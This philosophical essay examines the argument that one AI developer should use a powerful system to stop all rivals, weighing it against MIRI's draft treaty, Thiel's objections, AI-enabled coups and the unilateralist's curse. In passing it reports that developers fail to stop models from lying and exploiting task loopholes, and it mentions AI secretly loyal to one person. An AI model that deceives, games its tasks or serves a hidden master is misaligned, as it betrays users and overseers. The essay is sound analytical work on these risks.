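3. One group will have a safe system, strong enough to stop the others, before that happens.
4. Nothing less coercive would stop the others in time.
5. That group would neither abuse its control nor lose it to someone who would.
6. People ought to do whatever is necessary to prevent extinction, if the result is less bad than extinction.
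7. So that group ought to use its system to stop everybody else, and keep control for as long as the danger lasts.

Most of these premises are unstated, so a critic could deny that the conclusion follows. But proponents can offer some support for each premise.

### How deadly, and how many builders

The best support for line 1 comes from how companies make AI. Engineers train a modern system instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and the training sets billions or trillions of numbers that nobody understands well enough to predict what the system will do in a new situation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, add that developers already fail to stop their systems from lying to users and exploiting loopholes in their tasks. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents from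 leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at everything.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defended line 1 in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a review on the national security website Lawfare, their thesis depends on three questions they have not settled: how hard alignment is, whether an unaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. In *AI as Normal Technology*, also from 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power over the world. They expect companies, laws and habits to control how quickly capability turns into power. AI has improved rapidly since then, but their argument was mainly about how fast people put it to use.

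These objections make line 1 uncertain without showing that it is false. Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. The argument can be made with that figure, but then line 6 becomes harder to apply. People might accept one group's rule to escape certain death but not to remove a 10 per cent risk.

Line 2 looks stronger. By 2025 developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10²⁵ calculations each, a scale GPT-4 was the first to reach, according to the *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Scher and his colleagues at MIRI estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

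Yet nearly all these developers depend on the same few suppliers. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC uses. Many groups can train powerful AI because governments let them buy the chips. Line 2 therefore describes a result of current policy, which governments could change.

### The group that gets there first

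Yudkowsky himself gives the best reasons to doubt line 3. He thinks nobody is on course to make superintelligence safe, and that developers will have to succeed on the first attempt that could kill everyone. He also thinks no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop every other group, because a system that could stop them all could kill everyone if its makers had made a mistake. *AGI Ruin* therefore describes what a group would have to do and argues that nobody is close to being able to do it.

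A proponent can make the weaker claim that *if* a group had such a system, it ought to use it. But the group would have to judge the safety of its own system, and the first group to decide is unlikely to be the best judge. Suppose a careful group tests for a year and is right 95 per cent of the time when it says its system is safe. A hasty group tests for a month and is right 60 per cent of the time when it says so. If whoever first believes that its system is safe should stop the rest, the hasty group will act first, and the risk of disaster will be 40 per cent instead of 5. The careful group can foresee this, so it has a reason to cut its own tests short.

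The researcher Andrew Critch predicted such a race in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He argued that a company does harm merely by intending to shut down its rivals, because they will learn of the plan from departing staff, fear for their property and safety, and take more risks to build powerful AI first. This resembles the quarrel between the general's staff and the admiral's, except that neither side can be sure it can control its AI.

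### Whether anything milder would work

Critch accepts that AGI could cause extinction and that, if other projects keep running, one of them will probably build an unsafe system, though he would say that "the world", not "the group", lets them run. He denies that the first group must therefore stop the others by force. A company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it reaches AGI, and it can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders can then help regulate everyone. Critch agrees that humanity should have some means of shutting down dangerous AI in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan it.

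A commenter answered that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. On this view, people who favour pivotal acts have considered governments but don't expect to persuade them. The dispute is therefore about what evidence would persuade governments, and how fast. This connects lines 3 and 4, because a group that could overpower every rival on earth would have extraordinary evidence to show governments. Greater confidence in line 3 therefore makes line 4 less plausible, unless rivals are so close behind that governments have no time to respond.

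In the LessWrong discussion *pivotal acts means something specific*, a contributor objects that the term "pivotal act" nudges people towards heroic actions, which mostly aren't how people make complex systems safer. That is a good reason to look harder for less dramatic solutions, but line 4 could still be true.

Critch proposed one such solution two months later in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. Several states and companies would each build part of a worldwide defence that could shut down machines running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied by asking how "the world global dictatorship" operating it would monitor every computer and what it would do to countries that refused. He said he had chosen the example of burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that nobody could tell whether Critch's plan was less frightening until Critch made it more specific.

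Dividing the work among many institutions affects who can stop the operators, though Yudkowsky was right that it doesn't help the person whose computer they shut down. If five states each control a necessary part, any of them can stop an abuse by refusing to take part, but nobody outside a company that controls every part can do that.

### Who controls the controllers

Proponents of line 5 can point out that people have sometimes given up absolute power. The Roman dictator Sulla killed thousands of his opponents and then resigned. A group might also use its AI system once, to block the immediate danger, and then hand it over to someone else. People who worry enough about extinction to plan for it may also be more conscientious than most rulers.

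The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho doubts that this is enough. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he asks who will control the people who control the AI, and thinks their tyranny "may not be much better than AI Armageddon". Throughout history the rich and powerful have depended on other people to work and fight for them. If machines do both, a country's wealth and military strength no longer depend on its population, and its rulers lose their reason to pay for schools or put up with elections. Carvalho considers this extreme unlikely but thinks it is becoming more likely.

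Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a related argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse. Hardliners who tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991 failed within three days, partly because an elite unit would not storm the Russian parliament. An army of obedient machines would have stormed it. Davidson and his co-authors also worry about AI systems secretly loyal to one person and leaders who keep the most capable systems to themselves.

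Jean Hampton argued against Hobbes that subjects only lend a ruler his power and can take it back. These arguments also weaken that objection, because a ruler whose police, soldiers and workers are machines does not get his power from his subjects.

The group must also avoid losing control to a thief, a usurper or a worse successor. If the chance of that were 2 per cent a year, the chance over fifty years would be about 64 per cent. A monopoly lasting only a year or two faces much less of this risk, so a proponent should say how it would end and who could end it.

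*The Possessed Machines* came close to attacking line 5 when it objected that nobody could check the controlling group or escape from it. It presented this as a description of how monstrous the conclusion was. The objection works better as a reason to doubt line 5, because proponents can't then accuse it of begging the question. Their argument needs the group to stay good, and the paper pointed out that nothing would make it do so.

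Whether line 6 favours control depends on the figures in line 1. Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks everyone will almost certainly die otherwise. If the AGI might kill all eight billion, a 50 per cent risk is much better than certain extinction but five times as bad as a 10 per cent risk of it. Readers who think his bargain mad may just disagree with him about line 1. They may also remember his earlier rule against seizing power for everybody's good.

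### A treaty instead of a monopoly

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that if all the powerful groups held back together, they would only gain time, unless progress in chips and software stopped worldwide. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty meant to stop both. They think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concede that the political will does not yet exist. In effect, they reject line 4, provided that the United States and China can agree.

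Under the draft treaty, nobody may train an AI using more than 10²⁴ calculations, and inspectors must approve and monitor any training that uses more than 10²². Anyone who owns more than 16 advanced chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) must keep them in monitored facilities. Governments must restrict research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. People may keep using existing AI and develop narrow systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis.

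The table compares this with a monopoly held by one group, using the treaty's terms as MIRI summarises them.

| | One group's monopoly | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The group | A council, at first only the United States and China |
| Who can block a decision | Nobody outside the group | Any member of the council |
| When others review it | Whenever the group allows | At a conference every three years |
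| How to leave | No way out | Twelve months' notice, while the others make sure the leaver can't build superintelligence |
| Who can report abuses | Anyone brave enough | Whistleblowers, through protected channels |
| When it may use force | Whenever the group chooses | In an emergency or after other methods fail, with public reasons and a review by the council |

The draft treaty does not create despotism between the United States and China, since each can veto the other's proposals and withdraw. Other countries have less protection. They have no vote unless the council admits them, and the ban on building superintelligence applies to them even if they leave the treaty. If they try to build it, they may face sanctions, cyber operations or, as a last resort, a military strike.

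Under this arrangement, two strong states dominate weaker ones, and the weaker states could fairly object. It is still far from despotism, because the council's authority covers only one activity. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also privileges a few states, and it has not made them rulers of everyone else.

The draft's safeguards have weaknesses too. A veto helps only if the two governments disagree, and both might want to use the inspections to watch their own citizens. The veto also makes the ban hard to lift, because either government could block a higher limit long after most scientists thought it safe. Outsiders would struggle to judge whether the ban was still necessary, because the treaty's technical body would keep the details of its tests on new AI secret unless its director decided that releasing them would reduce the risk of extinction.

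A more serious danger is that the controls will have to spread. Sixteen of the chips have roughly the power of 50 to 160 home computers. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, the need would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years, and work that now takes 16 chips would fit on one or two home computers. Inspectors would then have to watch households, and the treaty would begin to resemble the surveillance that Bostrom described.

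The treaty restricts research partly to keep the number of inspectors from growing, but the restrictions also forbid scientists to study or share certain ideas. MIRI cites as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some nuclear information secret from the moment it was discovered. A supporter of the treaty has to accept either that limit on science or a growing number of inspectors.

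Scher and colleagues admit that their proposal creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think the present course creates more. Carvalho's and Davidson's arguments support the claim about the present course. The proposal compares less well if the halt lasts for decades, as they say it might, because emergency institutions that last that long acquire staff, fixed routines and opponents. A defender of monopoly can object that every safeguard gives the ban a way to fail, since a veto can delay action and a withdrawal can start a race. That is true, and keeping a check on the council means accepting those risks.

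### Calls for a ban without a full plan

Most people who want to stop superintelligence have not drafted anything so detailed. Scher and colleagues report that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition until most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the project. The charge of despotism looks misplaced here, because the statement sets conditions for ending the ban, including public support. But it does not specify who would enforce the ban or decide when scientists had reached a consensus.

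The need for force depends on how many governments want the ban. Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. But Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, that a few states might be reckless enough to proceed, so a treaty would need real monitoring and strict enforcement. The site also offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which says that its drafters are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

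If most governments agree with Miotti, they will have a motive to watch one another, like the fishers at Alanya who guarded their own turns at the good sites. MIRI's draft relies on this motive by having the United States and China use their own intelligence services to check compliance. If few governments agree, enforcing the ban will take more force. Someone who calls every such ban despotic must show that nothing short of despotism could enforce it.

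### Thiel's mirror image

The American investor Peter Thiel comes close to arguing exactly that. In an interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in June 2025, he said that people's default answer to every threat to humanity is world government. He wondered whether a world authority that controlled every computer would be a jump from the frying pan into the fire. He did not call the dangers imaginary. But he imagined the Antichrist coming to power by talking about Armageddon all the time and promising peace and safety. Without the theology, and with some gaps filled, the argument runs roughly like this:

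1. Many people fear that nuclear weapons, engineered germs or AI will destroy humanity.
2. People who are frightened enough will accept a world authority with the power to stop dangerous technology.
3. Such an authority can succeed only by controlling everyone.
4. Once it controls everyone, nobody will be able to remove it.
5. Permanent totalitarian rule is at least as bad as the dangers that frightened people.
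6. So people ought to resist calls to halt technology.

Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone could call line 6 monstrous, since following it would mean letting a possibly fatal technology go ahead. This objection has the same weakness as calling the pivotal act monstrous. Thiel could reply that a permanent world tyranny is monstrous too, and neither side would have learned which of its premises to doubt.

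Russell's career supports line 2, since fear of the bomb led him towards supporting a world government and close to supporting preventive war. Frightened governments sometimes take new powers quickly, as the United States did when it passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of September 2001. But fear of nuclear war has lasted since 1945 and produced treaties and inspectors but no world state. The Soviet Union rejected the United States' 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy.

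Thiel supports line 3 with an argument from science fiction. Palladium's *The Dostoevskian Moment* reports his claim on Joe Rogan's podcast that a civilisation able to travel faster than light must either control its members completely or consist of perfectly unselfish ones, because anyone in it could launch a devastating weapon. This is plausible when everybody has the weapon, but it doesn't apply when only a few can make one, because inspectors can then watch those few and leave everyone else alone, as they do with nuclear reactors. Training the most advanced AI still takes thousands of specialised chips, so AI is at present closer to the second case.

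If anyone became able to build a deadly superintelligence at home, Thiel's choice between demons and angels would apply to AI. People are not angels, so only total control would be left. Someone who hates total control therefore has a reason to accept narrow controls now, while they can still work. Thiel could answer that governments will never keep them narrow. The falling cost of training makes that a serious reply to MIRI, but it is a forecast, and he would need evidence for it.

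Douthat asked Thiel whether a tyrant might welcome the tools made by Palantir, the data-analysis company that Thiel co-founded and that sells to armies and police forces. The question is fair, and so is the suspicion that people at AI companies enjoy the idea of saving the world by taking charge of it. In both cases, a suspect motive is a reason to check the premises, but it doesn't refute them.

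Thiel also assumes, without saying so, that leaving AI alone will not lead to tyranny too. Without that assumption, his readers have no reason to prefer an open race to a world authority. Carvalho and Davidson both describe how a company, a general or an elected leader could use AI to take power without anyone founding a world state. The argument for a pivotal act depends on one group not abusing its control of AI, and Thiel must assume much the same about whoever wins the race.

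## What critics and proponents owe each other

Thiel and the advocates of a pivotal act could each try to place the burden of proof on the other side by asking it to prove its assumption about who will control AI. The party with this burden must support its claim or lose. In a criminal court the prosecution has it, so the accused can say nothing and still go free.

Outside courts, it is less clear that either side has a special burden of proof. *Putting the burden of proof in its place* (Dare and Kingsbury, 2008) argues that when people only want to find the truth, each side normally owes reasons for whatever it claims. *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) points out that a court must decide, so it needs a threshold such as reasonable doubt. A discussion can succeed by moving somebody from 30 per cent confidence in a claim to 50 per cent.

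Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, in *Burdens of proof and the case for unevenness*, distinguish having enough evidence for a claim from having to give other people arguments for it. A person can have enough evidence and still have no reason to take on the task of arguing for the claim. What a critic of despotism owes therefore depends on the critic's aim.

### Believing, persuading and refusing

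Suppose a citizen reads the case for giving the general unlimited power during the epidemic and only wants to decide what to believe. She needs evidence, but she doesn't owe anyone a rebuttal. If her grounds for condemning despotism are stronger than her grounds for believing all the premises, she can reject the conclusion without knowing which premise is false. She still has a reason to look for the false premise, because she might discover, as Hobbes did with Euclid, that she was wrong to reject the conclusion.

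To change the staff's minds, the critic has to show them a fault they can recognise, because they already agree that despotism is terrible. A false premise is usually the clearest such fault. Her duty to find one is strongest here because she will probably fail to persuade them without it.

If a general orders a clerk to draw up arrest lists, the clerk may want only to take no part. He should have good grounds for thinking it wrong to make the lists, and should consider who might die if he refuses. But he doesn't have to convince the general, and he can refuse without knowing which premise of the staff's argument is false.

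The minister who can veto the general's decree owes more than the clerk, because she decides for everybody. She has to compare the risks of signing and refusing, and tell the public how she compared them. Walton (2010) distinguishes deliberation, in which people try to settle what to do, from persuasion, in which they try to prove or disprove a claim, and thinks deliberation typically turns into persuasion partway through. The minister may start by asking how to stop the disease and end up having to persuade her cabinet. At that point she needs to look for the false premise, though she can veto the decree before she finds it.

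### Restating the argument

Critics who want to persuade should first make sure they understand the argument. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends rules, reprinted in The Marginalian (2014), that he credits to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The critic first restates the other person's position so clearly and fairly that its holder says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic then lists points of agreement and anything learned from the other person before criticising. According to LSE (2017), Rapoport never wrote the rules down in this form, and Dennett reconstructed them from memory.

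Dennett's reason is practical. In a passage that Farnam Street reprints, he warns that critics who enjoy hunting for contradictions tend to read their opponents uncharitably, which gives them easy targets that have little to do with the real dispute. A critic who tells the general's staff that no man deserves unlimited power makes this mistake, because the staff already agree.

But a rule that requires the holder's approval lets him escape criticism by rejecting every restatement. Shigalyov accused Verhovensky of misunderstanding the manuscript even after having it in his hands. A critic can respond by quoting the proponent's words and letting other readers judge whether the restatement is fair. Restating a bad argument well may also win it supporters. That risk is a reason to publish the objections alongside the restatement, and it gives people whom the general is about to arrest a good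 excuse for ignoring the rule.

### What exactly the critic denies

*The burden of criticism* (van Laar and Krabbe, 2011) gives an example in which Bruce says that a test tube contains no living organism because it contains no phosphorus. If Wilma asks "Are you sure?", he doesn't learn what would satisfy her. If she asks whether arsenic might replace phosphorus, he knows what to rule out. If she says that the tube does contain life, she has made a claim of her own and must defend it if he asks.

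The table applies this to the staff's premise that only the general's unlimited rule can stop the disease. The last row adds the case of rejecting the argument because of its conclusion.

| What the critic says | What the critic owes |
|---|---|
| "How do you know?" | Nothing more, though a reason for the doubt would help |
| "Could a quarantine work if courts reviewed it?" | Nothing more, since the staff now know what they must rule out |
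| "The premise is false." | Evidence that something else would stop the disease |
| "I can't fault any line, but the conclusion is false." | Grounds for rejecting the conclusion, and an admission that some premise must be false |

Critics should also say how sure they are that the conclusion is false. A critic who is 60 per cent sure and one who is 99 per cent sure may both say "I reject this". Fairly modest evidence about the disease might change the first critic's mind, but the staff would waste their time offering it to the second.

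A critic who denies a premise may have to revise other beliefs too. Van Laar and Krabbe hold that someone who accepted an argument and later challenges its conclusion must also withdraw a premise or the link between the premises and the conclusion. Suppose a critic rejects the general's decree because no government may ever confine people without a court hearing first. The critic must then also oppose an ordinary two-day quarantine for travellers. If that seems absurd, the critic can instead say that a court must be able to review any confinement soon afterwards. This narrower claim is easier to defend and still rules out the general's decree.

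Van Laar and Krabbe place a heavier duty on anyone who challenges something both sides took for granted. The challenger must explain the challenge and, if asked, show that it is appropriate. The philosopher Michael Rescorla, whom they quote, agrees that the challenger must explain but denies that the challenger has a burden of proof. In a free country, people usually assume that somebody must be able to stop a ruler, so the general's staff are the challengers and should explain themselves. Under a despot, people may assume the opposite, and then a democrat has to explain first. The rule can therefore settle who should explain first without settling who is right.

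Marcelo Dascal, replying to van Laar and Krabbe at the same conference, objected that their cooperative duties make no sense in a dispute where each side only wants to win. He is right about such disputes. An opposition leader trying to defeat the decree in parliament has no duty to help the staff repair their argument, but he still must not misrepresent it to the members whose votes he wants.

### Whether critics owe an alternative

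The staff may answer any objection by asking what the critic would do instead. This is reasonable, because a country facing an epidemic has to choose a response, even if it chooses to do nothing. The staff claim only that despotism is the least bad option. A critic avoids the hardest part of the question unless they name an option at least as good or explain why despotism would be wrong even if it were the least bad. Critch's commenter made a similar complaint about his proposal.

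The case against requiring an alternative is that people can know a remedy is bad without having a better one. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, doctors bled patients for almost every fever. Someone who noticed that bled patients died more often could rightly object without being able to cure a fever. Requiring an alternative would also silence the people with the most to lose. The general's subjects can say what his prisons are like, but few of them can design a public health service. The staff claimed that nothing else would work, so they, rather than their critics, need to have examined the alternatives.

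Critics who deny the staff's claim don't need a complete plan, just as they don't need to know which premise is false to know that one is. But if the decision can't wait, a critic with a vote should say what the country should do now, even if that is to carry on as before, and should admit what harm may follow if the staff are right about the disease.

### What the proponent owes

Proponents should begin by listing their premises, including who the ruler will be, who chooses him, who will succeed him, and what will make him use the power for its stated purpose. They usually say far more about the danger than about the person who is to deal with it.

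Proponents should also be less sure of their premises if the conclusion is implausible, just as critics should be less sure that the conclusion is false if the premises are plausible. Suppose the staff have two independent premises and are 80 per cent sure of each. They might report that their conclusion is at least 64 per cent likely, but that figure leaves out any doubts they had about the conclusion itself. If they had separately thought it only 5 per cent likely that the general should have unlimited power, then ruling out the impossible combination of true premises and a false conclusion, as in the earlier examples, leaves them 13 per cent sure of the conclusion and 49 per cent sure of each premise.

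Proponents must then show that milder measures would fail, and it isn't enough to show that each one probably would. If four milder measures each have an independent 40 per cent chance of stopping the disease, and the country can try all four in time, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will work.

The Canadian philosopher Ralph Johnson holds that a complete argument has a second part, the "dialectical tier", in which the arguer answers objections and deals with rival positions. In *More on Arguers and Their Dialectical Obligations* (2001), he calls this duty "conditional and proportional". It applies to people who want to keep taking part in the argument, and its extent depends on their situation. An arguer who faces too many objections to answer should prioritize those that come with reasons and could defeat the argument.

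*Arguing Forever?* (Govier 1997) addresses the worry that this duty never ends, since a reply is itself an argument that may need replies. Govier therefore distinguishes an exhaustive case, which answers every objection raised so far, from a good case, which answers the significant ones. She counts an objection as significant if it would defeat the argument or if the audience takes it seriously. She also reports a study by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn, who interviewed 160 people about questions such as what causes unemployment. Half of them could not state an objection to their own view, so a proponent of despotism should ask opponents for objections rather than rely on thinking them up alone.

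Adler (2004), in *Shedding Dialectical Tiers*, denies that arguers have such a duty. He thinks it would demand too much of them and that a community can deal with objections better than one arguer can. He also thinks an arguer with good reason to believe an objection fails may dismiss it without explaining why. Aikin (2018), in *Why the Dialectical Tier is an Epistemic Animal*, replies that the dismissal leaves a listener who takes the objection seriously with no reason to accept the conclusion, even if the arguer is right.

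Adler's view is sensible for most arguments. If an economist ignores an objection to a new tax, other economists can take it up next year, and parliament can repeal the tax. But the general's staff propose to give one man the power to silence everyone who might later raise or answer objections. They can't leave objections to a community that their own proposal may shut down, so before he takes power they owe something closer to Govier's exhaustive case.

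### Drastic acts and the cost of waiting

It is tempting to say that anyone who proposes a drastic act must meet a higher standard of proof. *Burden of Proof* (2012), an article in the Yale Law Journal, explains that a stricter standard changes how errors divide between wrongly holding people liable and wrongly letting them off. Statisticians face a similar choice. *Hypothesis Tests in Risk Assessment* notes that with a fixed amount of data, nobody can reduce false alarms and missed dangers at once, so the right balance depends on how harmful each error is. For a single decision, the confidence a person needs before acting is:

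harm of wrongly acting ÷ (harm of wrongly acting + harm of wrongly refusing)

If wrongly giving the general unlimited power is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing it, the minister should be more than 90 per cent sure that he needs it before she signs. The threshold falls to 50 per cent if the two mistakes are equally bad, and to 10 per cent if wrongly refusing is nine times as bad.

The staff can therefore fairly reply that inaction may be irreversible too, since the disease could kill half the country. So the permanence of the general's rule doesn't by itself put the heavier burden on the staff.

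Permanence matters more when the minister can learn by waiting. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that only the general's rule will stop the disease, and that either mistake does 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 40 units from signing now and 60 from refusing for good. But in a month the doctors will know for certain whether his rule is necessary. If a month's delay does 10 units of harm when his rule is necessary and none otherwise, the expected harm from waiting is only 6 units. Waiting remains the best choice until the harm from a necessary rule being delayed reaches about 67 units.

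A minister can usually reverse a refusal to sign, but can't restore the checks on power after signing them all away. This is a good reason to put the heavier burden on the staff, unless the disease will do most of its damage before the doctors report. In that case, the staff must supply evidence for the deadline, since even a confident prediction can be wrong, as Russell's was in 1947.

### Ten people who could each act alone

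In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, released a dozen or two rabbits from England on his estate, expecting them to do little harm. Their descendants stripped large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the case to show that when any one of several people can act for everybody, the one who acts will tend to be the one who most overestimates the benefits, even if they all mean well.

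Suppose that an act would be harmful, and that each of *N* people has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging it justified. The chance that at least one of them does it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With ten people and a 10 per cent chance of error each, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent.

| Each person's chance of error | 1 person | 5 people | 10 people | 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
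| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

If ten groups could each seize control of a dangerous technology for everyone's good, the chance that at least one of them errs would depend on how independent their judgments were. If they judged independently, each would need to keep its own chance of error to about 1 per cent to hold the overall chance to 10 per cent. If they all relied on the same reasoning, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the overall chance would be closer to 10 per cent even if each group's own chance of error were 10 per cent.

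*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem in auctions. The winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else valued the item less. A sensible bidder allows for this before bidding. Similarly, a group about to act alone should ask why others who could have acted decided against it.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that the members of a group share their evidence first. If they still disagree, each can keep their own opinion but leave the decision to the group, for instance by majority vote. In the example with ten people, the chance that at least six wrongly favour the act is about 1 in 7,000. The three philosophers also warn that people who thought the act wrong may never have acquired the means to do it, so a vote among those who have the means would leave them out. A vote on who should rule a country would have this fault if only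 groups with armies took part.

The curse also applies to critics. If ten people can each veto a good measure, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is again a 65 per cent chance that somebody blocks it. Under MIRI's draft treaty, with only two members on the council, the same error rate would give a 19 per cent chance. A critic who can stop an action alone therefore has the same reason as a would-be ruler to consult the others first.

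The main objection comes from history. In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the study would presumably have voted against releasing it. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might not have improved the historical record, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the lone dissenters who succeeded and forget the ones who did harm, and that a vote including the public might have supported Ellsberg.

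Ellsberg's example does little to support someone who wants to seize power alone. He gave documents to the public, which could read and judge them for itself, and the government could still put him on trial, as it did. If he had been wrong, other people could have said so and punished him, but nobody could do that to a general with unlimited power.
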